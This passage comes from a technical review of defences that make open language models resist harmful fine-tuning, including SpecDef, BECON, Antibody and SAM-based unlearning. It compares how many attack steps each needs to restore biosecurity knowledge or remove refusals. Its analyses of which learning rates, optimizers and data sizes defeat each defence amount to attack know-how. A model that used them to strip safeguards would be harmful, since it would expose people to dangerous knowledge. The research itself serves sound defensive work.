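| ViT, cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 35 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | × 21 | × 0.70 | 41 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

The ratios are averages, so they don't exactly match the quotients of the other columns. On ImageNet, the useful task, ResNet18 lost 3 to 6 percentage points, while the ViT gained 1.0 to 1.4.

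In a direct test on the car task, accuracy rose more slowly with the full method than with any of the alternatives. But the attacker in this test could use only linear probing, which trains a final linear layer and leaves the rest of the network frozen. Someone who downloads a model can train all of it, and could change the features that make the task hard.

The condition numbers are also rough estimates. Zheng and colleagues computed them on groups of 100 images to save memory, then averaged the results. A Hessian estimated from 100 images has at most 100 nonzero singular values, but ResNet18 produces 512 features per image, so the estimates miss many of the flattest directions, which matter most for slow learning.

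### What SpecDef changes

Rosati and colleagues call their method SpecDef, short for spectral deformation. It selects some of a model's weight matrices, usually five at random, and multiplies the 25 largest singular values of each by a large number. It then inserts a new layer next to each matrix to cancel the effect on the output. It involves no training and took under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

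Models still worked normally afterwards. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on four general benchmarks changed by no more than one point.

An example with single weights shows how training affects such a model. A layer that multiplies its input by 2 is changed to multiply by 20,000, and a new layer after it multiplies by 0.0001. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one step can change the new layer's weight from 0.0001 to 0.00011, which changes the output by 10%. If the new layer's weight were 1, the same step would change the output by 0.001%.

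SpecDef makes each fine-tuning step change the model's behaviour far more. Too large a change can ruin the model, but a smaller increase may help the attacker learn faster.

Rosati and colleagues tested the link with sharpness in three tiny networks with layers six units wide. As they raised a singular value from 1 to 50, the Hessian's largest singular value rose, and so did the number of gradient descent steps needed to reach a fixed loss. However, they set the learning rate to 0.1 divided by the Hessian's largest singular value, so sharper networks trained with lower learning rates. The result confirms that sharpness slows an attacker who has to stay below the stability threshold. In the language model experiments, they varied the multiplier and the learning rate separately.

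### Relearning dangerous knowledge

The main experiment fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,020 questions from WMDP-bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It then tested them on 255 other questions. Each run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when perplexity on Wikipedia text doubled, or after 510 steps.

Rosati and colleagues treat a doubling of perplexity as divergence and count it as a success for the defence, because an attacker wants a working model. They take this rule from Henderson and colleagues, who proposed "self-destructing models" in 2023. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* mentions CTRAP, a trap-based method from 2025, among defences that erase harmful knowledge or hinder training on it, but doesn't test CTRAP in its main experiments.

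The table gives the average number of steps per run at three learning rates, with final accuracy in brackets. An entry of 510 means the attack usually ran out of time.

| Model | Accuracy at start | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48% | 93 (61%) | 20 (63%) | 10 (61%) |
| ELM | 20% | 120 (61%) | 23 (62%) | 20 (67%) |
| RMU | 26% | 510 (56%) | 30 (63%) | 23 (65%) |
| GradDiff | 23% | 510 (44%) | 70 (62%) | 50 (62%) |
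| NPO | 28% | 510 (51%) | 40 (62%) | 46 (63%) |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | 510 (46%) | 43 (63%) | 63 (65%) |
| RepNoise | 33% | 510 (47%) | 30 (63%) | 33 (65%) |
| TAR | 29% | 510 (31%) | 66 (64%) | 66 (62%) |
| ELM with SpecDef (multiplier of 10,000) | 20% | 10 (20%), diverged | 10 (19%), diverged | 10 (20%), diverged |

ELM, RMU, GradDiff and NPO are unlearning methods, and RepNoise and TAR were designed specifically to resist later fine-tuning. All six failed within 70 steps, on average, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ or above. Adding SAM to NPO made little difference. It lowered the final accuracy from 51% to 46% at the lowest learning rate, but at 10⁻⁵ it delayed the attack by only about three steps. The gap at 3 × 10⁻⁵ was larger, but so was the variation between runs.

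A model from the Deep Ignorance project resisted fine-tuning for longer. Its developers had filtered dangerous material out of the pre-training text, so there was less knowledge to recover. It was still at 48% after 510 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and reached 62% after about 126 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Its step counts aren't directly comparable with Llama's because the models differ, but it resisted fine-tuning without training diverging.

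The Llama rows may not all start from the same base model either. Rosati and colleagues used public models from other groups, and they name the base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one place and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in another.

### Divergence is a different result from slow learning

SpecDef was the only defence in the table that stopped the attack at every learning rate, and it did so by making the model diverge. This happened even though the attacks used learning rate warmup and gradient clipping, which helped sharp networks train in experiments by Gilmer and colleagues. Most runs with a multiplier of 10,000 ended at step 10, when warmup had raised the learning rate to only about a fifth of its peak.

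With SpecDef, fine-tuning can destroy knowledge that a model already has, not just fail to teach it more. One model that had never undergone unlearning answered about half of the WMDP-bio questions correctly before the fine-tuning attack. With SpecDef and a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged and accuracy fell to between 18% and 24%.

This can still be a useful defence, since an attacker gains little from a broken model. But the experiment doesn't measure how many steps a stable attack would need. Rosati and colleagues didn't test learning rates below 10⁻⁶ in the main comparison, because the undefended models couldn't reach the target in 510 steps at those rates.

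Because a run ends when perplexity doubles, it can't show whether the model would have collapsed permanently or recovered from a temporary spike, as in the catapult effect. Either outcome would count as a success for the defence. The very low scores suggest serious damage in most of these runs, but only longer runs could show whether it lasts.

### Smaller multipliers can help the attacker

Rosati and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions and answers, to remove its refusals. They stopped when an automated classifier labeled more than 60% of the model's answers harmful, or when perplexity doubled. SpecDef was less reliable here. With a multiplier of 10,000, at least one of the three runs diverged at each learning rate, but only the highest rate made all three diverge. With a multiplier of one million, every run diverged.

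When fine-tuning didn't diverge, the defence could make the attack faster. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the undefended model took about 63 steps to reach the harmfulness target. With the defence's multiplier set to 10,000, all three runs stopped at step 10. At least one of them had not diverged, so it must have reached the target in about a sixth of the steps the undefended model needed.

The outcome also depended on which layers SpecDef changed. When Rosati and colleagues repeated the experiment with five newly selected layers and the same multiplier, every run diverged at every learning rate. With only one layer, some runs at each rate did not diverge. More layers and larger multipliers made divergence more likely.

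GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern when fine-tuned on BeaverTails with LoRA, at higher learning rates than in the Llama experiments.

| Multiplier | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 580 steps, none diverged | 236 steps, none diverged | 193 steps, none diverged |
| 1,000 | 16 steps, some diverged | 10 steps, some diverged | 10 steps, all diverged |
| 10,000 | 10 steps, all diverged | 10 steps, all diverged | 10 steps, all diverged |

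With a multiplier of 1,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, at least one attack succeeded in about 20 steps, compared with 580 steps for the undefended model. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the defence fails at this setting.

The clearest example combined SpecDef with RepNoise. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, RepNoise alone kept harmfulness at about 10% after nearly 2,600 steps. Adding SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000 raised harmfulness to about 70% in 40 steps, and none of the runs diverged. Rosati and colleagues suggest that RepNoise may work by reducing curvature, in which case SpecDef would have undone its protection. SpecDef worked better with TAR. Together they made all runs diverge at lower multipliers than SpecDef needed alone.

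In these experiments, raising sharpness makes harmful fine-tuning faster over part of the range. Resistance appears only when sharpness is high enough to make the fine-tuning steps unstable, and that threshold depends on the learning rate, the layers and the task.

### Other optimizers and image generators

An optimizer that adapts to curvature might train a sharp model more effectively, so Rosati and colleagues repeated the relearning experiment with three such optimizers. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight, while Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole.

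Sophia did worst, with every run diverging at a multiplier of 1,000. AdaHessian did slightly better, but all its runs diverged at 10,000. Muon did best, though all its runs diverged at 100,000. With a multiplier of 1,000 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, Muon reached the accuracy target in about 140 steps, compared with 316 on the model without SpecDef. Results varied widely between runs, but here too a moderate multiplier seemed to help the attacker.

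SpecDef was also tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator whose safety training had removed most of its ability to produce nudity. The attack used LoRA fine-tuning meant to restore that ability. The attacked model produced nudity in 119 of 205 test images without a defence, 62 with an earlier method called IMMA, and none with SpecDef. A multiplier of 1,000 was enough when SpecDef changed all 48 of the selected weight matrices, but a multiplier of 10,000 was needed when it changed only 25. When it changed only one or five matrices, the attack largely succeeded.

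In a related experiment, the attacker tried to restore the generator's ability to imitate Van Gogh. At some of the strongest settings, SpecDef prevented this by making the attacked model useless, as it had with Llama. The model could produce only black images.

### The cost to honest users

SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, because the enlarged singular values are in the model's weights and affect training on any dataset. A hospital trying to adapt the model to its own records would face the same instability as an attacker. The benchmarks run after SpecDef don't measure this drawback, because they test the model before any fine-tuning.

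Some developers may find this acceptable, because they could release a model that people can run but can't easily adapt. But many people choose open models because they want to fine-tune them, and they would lose that benefit.

The protection also has a general limit, since a sufficiently knowledgeable and well-resourced attacker can undo it.

### BECON and the effect of small gradients

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* tests BECON, a more selective approach that tries to combine a plateau in the harmful-task loss with a high condition number. The plateau penalty gives most weight to the harmful examples whose loss would change most after a small step.

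To separate these effects, the paper reports an experiment in which a provider fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples from a customer. Most are mathematics problems from GSM8K, but 20% are harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to malicious requests that a moderation model flags.

| Training before release | Harmful score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
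| With the condition-number terms | 20.1% | 15.0% |
| With the plateau penalty | 10.4% | 15.1% |
| With both (BECON) | 3.7% | 15.4% |

The condition-number terms alone cut the harmful score by only about a sixth, while the plateau penalty alone cut it by more than half. Adding the condition-number terms to the plateau penalty cut the remaining score by almost two thirds. This is what the theory predicts if a bad condition number helps mainly when the gradient is already small.

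The ablation is still indirect evidence about curvature, because it compares harmful scores rather than the Hessian's singular values. The condition-number terms might help partly by changing the gradients in some other way.

### Three uses of BECON

The first application is a fine-tuning service, where the provider controls the learning rate and the attacker can only add harmful examples to the data. The researchers compared BECON with ordinary safety training and three other defences on three models and three harmless tasks. BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, a method called Booster scored 2.2% and BECON scored 2.5%.

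BECON's advantage was largest when the data contained many harmful examples. In the Llama mathematics experiment, its score rose to 7.1% when a quarter of the examples were harmful, compared with 13.5% for Booster and 27.9% for ordinary safety training. BECON had no advantage with entirely clean data, where it scored 1.9% and Booster scored 1.4%.

The second application is a model with public weights. The attacker trains Llama-2-7B only on harmful examples, using LoRA and AdamW, and can choose the learning rate and how long to train. The table shows harmful scores at several learning rates.

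| Learning rate | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 28.5% | 10.2% | 1.1% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 56.1% | 9.6% | 34.3% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 55.8% | 54.5% | 47.9% |
| 10⁻³ | 54.9% | 56.1% | 54.5% |

BECON gave strong protection at low learning rates and almost none at the highest. RepNoise did much better than BECON at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Longer training also weakened BECON's protection, with its harmful score rising from 1.0% after five passes through the data to 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. The paper describes BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, which fits these results.

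High learning rates made the attack on BECON more successful. If extreme sharpness were responsible for the protection, they should have made training diverge, as they did with SpecDef. The result suggests that the loss was not sharp enough to limit the attacker at these rates, and that small gradients explain more of BECON's effect than sharpness does.

In the third application, the researchers added BECON's penalties to NPO, the unlearning method from the Llama comparison, and tested whether Zephyr-7B-beta could relearn WMDP-bio material. After three passes through the relearning data, accuracy rose from 26% to 51% with NPO alone but stayed at 26% with BECON's penalties added. When the attacker had 60 examples, accuracy reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with the penalties.

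This is a large improvement, and it didn't require the model to diverge. But the comparison varies the number of examples and passes rather than the learning rate. In the experiments by Rosati and colleagues, several unlearning methods seemed to resist fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ but failed within a few dozen steps at 10⁻⁵. Testing BECON across a similar range of learning rates would show whether its advantage in unlearning lasts any longer than its advantage in the open-weight test.

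### How well harmless training survives

Unlike SpecDef, BECON leaves a model that people can still fine-tune. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B with BECON scored 93.5% on SST2, a test of sentiment in film reviews, compared with 93.9% without it. On AGNews, which tests sorting news stories by topic, the model scored higher with BECON, 88.5% compared with 84.1%. On GSM8K, a mathematics test, it scored lower, 16.0% compared with 18.2%.

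BECON also lowers accuracy on some benchmarks before any fine-tuning. Accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and by 3.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It hardly changed on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and rose by 3.6 points on TruthfulQA. The losses are small compared with the benefit of a complete block on fine-tuning, but they would matter to someone choosing between similar models.

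BECON's selectivity depends on the developer's harmful examples. It creates a plateau for those examples, and the paper warns that protection may be weaker against harmful behaviour that differs from them. SpecDef avoids this problem because it disrupts training on all data.

We can't say which method is strongest overall, because the main experiments with BECON don't include SpecDef or the method of Zheng and colleagues, and the results for each method come from its developers. Two separate groups tested the older defences TAR and RepNoise on harmful fine-tuning or relearning, and both found that these defences fail when the attacker uses a high enough learning rate.

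### Sharpening the part of a model that forgets

Sharpness can also affect unlearning itself. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) studied how to make image classifiers forget particular training images. They started with NegGrad, a standard method that raises the loss on the images to forget while lowering it on the rest. NegGrad kept the model more accurate on other images when run with SAM than with ordinary SGD, but the model often forgot the chosen images more completely with SGD.

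Tang and Khanna therefore designed Sharp MinMax to combine the two advantages. It divides the weights into two groups according to their gradients on the images to forget. It trains one group with SAM on the images to keep, and trains the other to forget while deliberately making the loss sharper. They reasoned that overfitting, though usually a fault, can help a model forget specific examples.

Each method's score measures how closely its accuracy on the forgotten, retained and new images matched that of a model retrained without the forgotten images. On ImageNet, NegGrad with SGD scored 83.8% on average, while Sharp MinMax scored 87.7% with SAM and 80.2% with SGD. The SGD version of Sharp MinMax also did worse than NegGrad on CIFAR-100, scoring 76.8% compared with 81.8%, while the SAM version scored above 90% in most settings.

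SAM seems essential to the improvement. Replacing SGD with SAM raised the ImageNet score by 7.5 points in Sharp MinMax but by less than one point in NegGrad. Dividing the weights and sharpening one group didn't help without SAM.

These scores measure how well a model forgets, not how well it resists relearning. On relearning, Tang and Khanna report that adding SAM to an unlearning method made the forgotten images harder to recover. They also say Sharp MinMax stays robust because an attack mostly affects the sharp group of weights, not the other group.

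That explanation is plausible, but Sharp MinMax differs from NegGrad in three ways: it divides the weights, uses SAM on one group and sharpens the other. To test the effect of sharpness, researchers would need to keep the division and SAM the same and vary only the sharpening. They would also need to compare models that have forgotten equally well, because a model that still recognizes many of the images has less to relearn.

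## Experiments that flatten the loss to resist fine-tuning

Some defences are meant to resist fine-tuning by flattening a loss. They often use ideas from SAM, which lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. The defences differ in which loss they flatten and when.

| Method | Loss it flattens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with SAM | The forgetting objective | Before release |
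| TAR, Booster and part of Antibody | The harmful-task loss | Before release |
| Antibody's refusal term | The safety loss, in the direction of a simulated attack | Before release |
| Adaptive SAM | The loss on the customer's data | During fine-tuning |

Only a provider can rely on a defence that runs during fine-tuning.

### A flat safety loss can hide a steep harmful loss

Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request only by refusing or complying. Let z be the natural logarithm of the odds of refusal, so at z = 10 the model is about 22,000 times as likely to refuse as to comply. The safety loss, which is low when the model refuses, is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or about 0.00005 at z = 10. The harmful-task loss, which is low when the model complies, is ln(1 + eᶻ), or about 10 at the same z.

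If fine-tuning lowers z from 10 to 9, the safety loss rises by only 0.00008, but the harmful loss falls by 1. Both losses have the same curvature with respect to z, which is almost zero at z = 10, but the slope of the safety loss is also almost zero there, while the slope of the harmful loss is about 1. Safety training can therefore make the safety loss very flat and still leave an attacker with a large gradient to follow.

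To flatten the harmful loss in this example, a developer has to make z less sensitive to the weights. Suppose z changes by a when some weight changes by 1. The gradient of the harmful loss with respect to that weight is then about a, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η lowers z by about ηa². With a = 1 and η = 0.01, an attacker needs about 1,100 steps to bring z from 10 to 0, where the model is as likely to comply as to refuse. With a = 0.1, this takes about 110,000 steps.

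A smaller a also makes the refusals more stable, because the weight has to move by 100 rather than 10 to bring z to 0, whatever data causes the movement. Measuring the safety loss at the released weights would barely reveal this difference, because that loss is nearly flat at z = 10 in both cases.

### Relearning as a change to the weights

Relearning starts from the unlearned weights and adds a change δ that brings the forgotten material back. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, point out that this resembles the worst-case change that SAM looks for. If the attacker's loss is the exact opposite of the forgetting objective, the most effective short δ is the one that raises the forgetting objective the most. They therefore solve

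min over w of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(w + δ) + λR(w) ],

where F is the forgetting objective, which is low when the model has forgotten, and R is the loss on text that the model should still know. The number λ sets the balance between them. The method applies SAM only to F and computes the gradient of R at the original weights.

For a small ρ, the inner maximum is about F plus ρ times the length of F's gradient, so SAM penalizes steep slopes. The gradient of this penalty is ρ times the Hessian multiplied by the unit vector along F's gradient, so SAM also depends on curvature.

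The analogy with a real attack is loose. Attackers usually minimize the ordinary next-word loss on the forgotten text, and the slope of that loss can differ from the slope of F. They can also move the weights much farther than ρ. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01, and a single step of Adam can move a large model's weights many times that distance. To resist such an attack, the protection has to extend far beyond the region that SAM searches.

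### How much knowledge comes back

Fan and colleagues unlearned biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned it on a few of the forgotten examples and tested it on WMDP-bio. They combined SAM with three unlearning methods, NPO, GradDiff and RMU. With NPO they also tried four other ways to smooth the loss:

- averaging the forgetting objective over random noise in the weights
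- penalizing the length of its gradient
- penalizing how much the gradient changes over a short step
- averaging the weights from several points in training

The table shows accuracy on WMDP-bio, where lower is better for the defender and random guessing gives 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before relearning | 20 examples, 1 pass | 60 examples, 1 pass | 20 examples, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
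| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO with random noise | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| NPO with curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |
| GradDiff | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff with SAM | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

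SAM protected best against fine-tuning of the five smoothing methods. Three passes of fine-tuning over 20 examples recovered slightly less knowledge with SAM than a single pass did without it. Adding examples weakened the protection faster than adding passes, and 60 examples brought accuracy to 55% even with SAM.

SAM helped RMU much less. RMU changes only three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can change all of them. The models that best resisted relearning also lost more general knowledge. NPO with SAM scored 42% on MMLU, compared with 57% for RMU. SAM accounts for little of that loss, since NPO alone scored only 44%.

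The gains were smaller on MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether a model has forgotten copyrighted text. The original model scored 58.3 on word-for-word recall of BBC news articles. NPO reduced this to zero, but relearning brought it back to 56.6 without SAM and 51.5 with it. For the Harry Potter books, recall was 99.6 before unlearning and returned to 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it.

The results also depend on the radius ρ. On the Harry Potter books, a radius of 0.001 left word-for-word recall after relearning at 70.9, higher than without SAM. A radius of 0.1 reduced recall to 53.0, but the model's score on the material it was supposed to keep fell to 23.9, from 35.5 at the usual 0.01.

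### What smoothing changes

To check whether SAM flattened the loss, Fan and colleagues plotted the next-word loss on the forgotten text as they moved the weights in random directions. The plot had a sharp peak around the model unlearned with NPO, and SAM and the other methods made it smoother. Fan and colleagues don't report Hessian eigenvalues. The plots are weak evidence about how the model would respond to an attack, because the loss can be flat in random directions and steep in the direction of harmful fine-tuning, as Chen and colleagues found.

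SAM also helped against adversarial prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. Fan and colleagues found that NPO alone barely changed the model's predictions for the first few words of a response, while the smoothed versions of NPO changed them more. SAM may therefore make the model forget more thoroughly, as well as flattening the loss.

The experiments by Fan and colleagues vary the number of examples and passes but not the attacker's learning rate. When Rosati and colleagues used higher learning rates to attack a Llama model trained to unlearn with SAM, the attack succeeded within a few dozen steps. Fan and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that SAM delays relearning from a small attack, but the delay may disappear when the attacker chooses better settings.

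### Keeping the attacker's loss high

Other defences flatten the harmful-task loss itself. One of the first, TAR (Tamirisa et al., 2024), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the released weights so that this loss is still high after a simulated attack.

If a developer simply maximizes the attacker's loss, that loss may jump at the start of an attack and then fall quickly. To protect against the recovery of dangerous knowledge, TAR instead trains the attacked model to have high entropy, which means that it spreads its probability over many possible next words. This is meant to keep the attacker's loss level throughout the attack. In later tests, attacks with higher learning rates overcame TAR, but newer methods still aim to keep the attacker's loss both high and level.

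Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, pursue this aim by looking only one short step ahead. They measure the sharpness of the harmful loss H as

S(w) = H(w) − min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of H(w + δ).

This is the largest fall in H that an attacker could achieve within a distance ρ. SAM searches for the highest nearby loss, while Antibody searches for the lowest nearby value of H because the attacker wants to reduce H.

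A penalty on S keeps the harmful gradient small, as BECON's plateau penalty does. With ρ = 0.1, for instance, keeping S below 0.001 limits the gradient's length to about 0.01. Antibody trains the model to refuse at the same time, which keeps H high and places the model on a plateau.

The strength of the penalty on S changes during training. If the safety training is already reducing S fast enough, the penalty is zero. Otherwise, it is just strong enough to produce the required reduction. With a constant strength, the update is the same as in Booster, a defence that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. In one test, replacing Booster's constant strength with the changing one reduced the harmful score from 15.9% to 9.0%.

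### The other two parts of Antibody

Even small harmful gradients can add up over many steps, so Nguyen and colleagues also change how the provider fine-tunes the model. For each example in a batch, they divide the probability the model assigns to the supplied answer by the probability it assigns to a stock refusal. They give more weight to examples with a higher ratio. If the logarithm of the ratio is 2 for a mathematics problem and −3 for a harmful request, the mathematics problem gets about 150 times as much weight.

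This works only while the model is still more likely to refuse harmful requests than to comply. Antibody's third part, the refusal term, helps keep it so. Before release, Antibody moves the weights a short distance down the gradient of the loss on harmful data, as an attacker would, and trains the model to refuse with those weights too. This flattens the safety loss in the direction that harmful fine-tuning is likely to take.

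To see what each part contributes, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems with 20% harmful examples, the same mixture as in the BECON test. Each row of the table adds one part to the row above.

| Defence | Harmful score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Add the flat harmful loss | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Add the weighting during fine-tuning | 4.4% | 13.8% |
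| Add the refusal term | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Flattening the harmful loss alone reduced harm by a little under half, about as much as BECON's plateau penalty did. The rest of the reduction, to a score of 1.2%, came after adding the weighting, which someone who downloads the model would not use. That score is therefore evidence about a fine-tuning service. The 13.0% score from flattening alone is a better guide to what flattening before release can do.

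### Why small harmful gradients help a provider

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the gradient of each training example at the start of fine-tuning. After the flattening step, harmful examples had smaller gradients than harmless ones. After ordinary safety training, the gradients of harmful examples remained large. These measurements are more direct evidence for the proposed mechanism than a harmful score alone.

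Small gradients on harmful examples are especially useful to the defender when the fine-tuning data also includes harmless examples. If the harmless examples produce most of the gradient, they also determine Adam's divisors, so making the harmful gradient ten times smaller reduces its influence to about a tenth. An attacker who trains only on harmful examples avoids this, because the divisors then shrink along with the gradients.

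The protection held across several tests. With Llama-2-7B, the harmful score was 1.5% after fine-tuning on film reviews and 1.2% after fine-tuning on news stories. With ordinary safety training, it was about 35% in both cases. When a quarter of the mathematics dataset was harmful, the score was 1.3%. Nguyen and colleagues used separate harmful examples for safety training, the attack and the final test, which avoids an overlap they found in earlier work.

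Antibody did worse on AlpacaEval, a more varied set of instructions, where fine-tuning lasted 100 passes instead of 20. Its harmful score there was 24.2%, compared with 11.4% for Lisa, a defence that alternates between the customer's data and safety examples during fine-tuning.

Combining Booster with Lisa worked about as well as Antibody. Averaged over three tasks, the combination scored 1.8% to Antibody's 1.3% on Llama-2-7B, and 2.7% to Antibody's 4.7% on Gemma-2-9B. So Antibody's weighting method may matter less than having one defence before fine-tuning and another during it.

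Antibody also costs more. Safety training took 5.8 hours instead of 1.0, and each fine-tuning run took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26.

### More data wears the protection down

An experiment with Booster shows how long a flat harmful loss can last without any defence during fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues varied the size of the customer's dataset, keeping 20% of it harmful, and then added Antibody's refusal term to Booster.

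| Examples | Booster | Booster with refusal term |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| 1,500 | 31.8% | 28.9% |
| 2,000 | 39.5% | 41.8% |
| 2,500 | 44.5% | 48.5% |

Booster almost completely protected the model against fine-tuning on 500 examples but failed with 2,500. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, so we would expect this result if a plateau slows the attack until the weights leave it. Fine-tuning can move the weights much farther than the one short step within which the loss is flat. The refusal term reduced harm at intermediate dataset sizes but not at the largest ones.

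### Safety training that flattens the loss but does not last

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also remove refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. The models then complied with none of the requests in HEx-PHI, a test of harmful instructions. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, they complied with 60% to 86% of those requests.

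Before this fine-tuning, the safety loss was unusually flat by the researchers' measure of sharpness, the top eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals. They estimated this matrix separately for different weight matrices. Safety training had lowered the top eigenvalue by about a factor of 100 in most layers.

After 100 harmless examples, the same measure rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the final layer but kept falling in the middle layers. For a model trained on science questions, the corresponding rise was only about 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests, but fine-tuning disrupts the final layers that turn this detection into a refusal.

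The speed of recovery fits this explanation. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0% after the fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after the fine-tuning on 5,000. In the version of the Llama model with more safety training, starting the answer with a refusal phrase also reduced compliance from 59.6% to 2.1%, without changing any weights.

The measurements of sharpness are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues computed their Fisher estimate from the gradients of the refusal's log-probability. In the two-answer example, these gradients almost vanish when z = 10 and grow as z falls. The estimate can therefore fall because the model becomes confident in its refusals, and rise because it loses that confidence. They also measured it on examples from the safety training set, where the model should be most confident. The later rise in sharpness may result from the loss of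 refusals rather than cause it.

Another test has a similar problem. Guo and colleagues copied the safe model's internal state after its last layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But a model computes its next word almost directly from this state, so copying it would restore most of the preference wherever in the model the damage began.

### Adaptive SAM and LoRA on harmless data

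Guo and colleagues then tested adaptive SAM and LoRA as ways to limit the damage during fine-tuning. Adaptive SAM, which scales its search to the size of each weight, flattened the loss on the Alpaca examples, so any effect on the safety loss was indirect. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, with the number of extra safety examples in brackets.

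| Model | Plain, 100 | Adaptive SAM, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Plain, 5,000 | Adaptive SAM, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (none) | 75.4 | 63.3 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 44.8 |
| Llama (256) | 85.7 | 77.6 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 67.3 | 58.8 |
| Llama (10,000) | 59.6 | 42.1 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 49.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen (none) | 63.6 | 32.7 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 60.3 | 9.1 |
| Qwen (256) | 72.4 | 18.7 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 52.1 | 21.2 |
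| Qwen (10,000) | 67.5 | 24.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 16.7 |

Adaptive SAM lowered the success rate by about 28 percentage points on average with 100 examples, and by about 11 points with 5,000. Guo and colleagues emphasize that the protection weakens at the larger size, but adaptive SAM still did better than plain fine-tuning in five of the six cases. The success rate was at least 34% in all of them, so none of these models was safe.

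The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flatness. Adaptive SAM used batches of 10 examples and plain fine-tuning used batches of 20, so adaptive SAM made twice as many updates. Each figure averages only two runs. Guo and colleagues don't report the safety Fisher after training with adaptive SAM or LoRA, so they haven't shown that either method works by keeping the safety loss flat.

LoRA protected the refusals better in every case and also preserved general knowledge. The Llama model with 10,000 safety examples scored 63% on MMLU before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, it scored 63% with LoRA, 36% with adaptive SAM and 28% with plain fine-tuning. Guessing would be expected to score 25%.

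### Steering fine-tuning away from unsafe directions

*Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related method that targets safety more directly. The paper reports that the gradient from harmless Alpaca data often points partly towards more harmful behaviour in Llama-2. The method compares safe and harmful answers to find this harmful direction, then temporarily changes the model's internal activations during fine-tuning to steer the updates away from it.

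They report an average harmful score of 23.1% across three models, compared with 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the models scored 32.5% before any fine-tuning, so the method seems to add safety training as well as preserve existing safeguards. They describe the method as only conceptually related to SAM, so the improvement is weak evidence that flatness helps models resist fine-tuning.

Conflict between gradients is also only part of the problem. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, it still complied with 54% of harmful requests, compared with 83% for random examples. A second selection method gave mixed results and did worse than random selection for one model.

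### Can a larger learning rate cancel the protection?

A flat loss allows a larger learning rate, which can cancel the protection that flatness gives. In the two-answer example, reducing a from 1 to 0.1 raised the number of steps from about 1,100 to 110,000 at η = 0.01. An attacker who trains only on harmful data can bring the number back to about 1,100 by raising η to 1. Training remains stable at this rate because the curvature of the harmful loss is never more than a²/4, or 0.0025.

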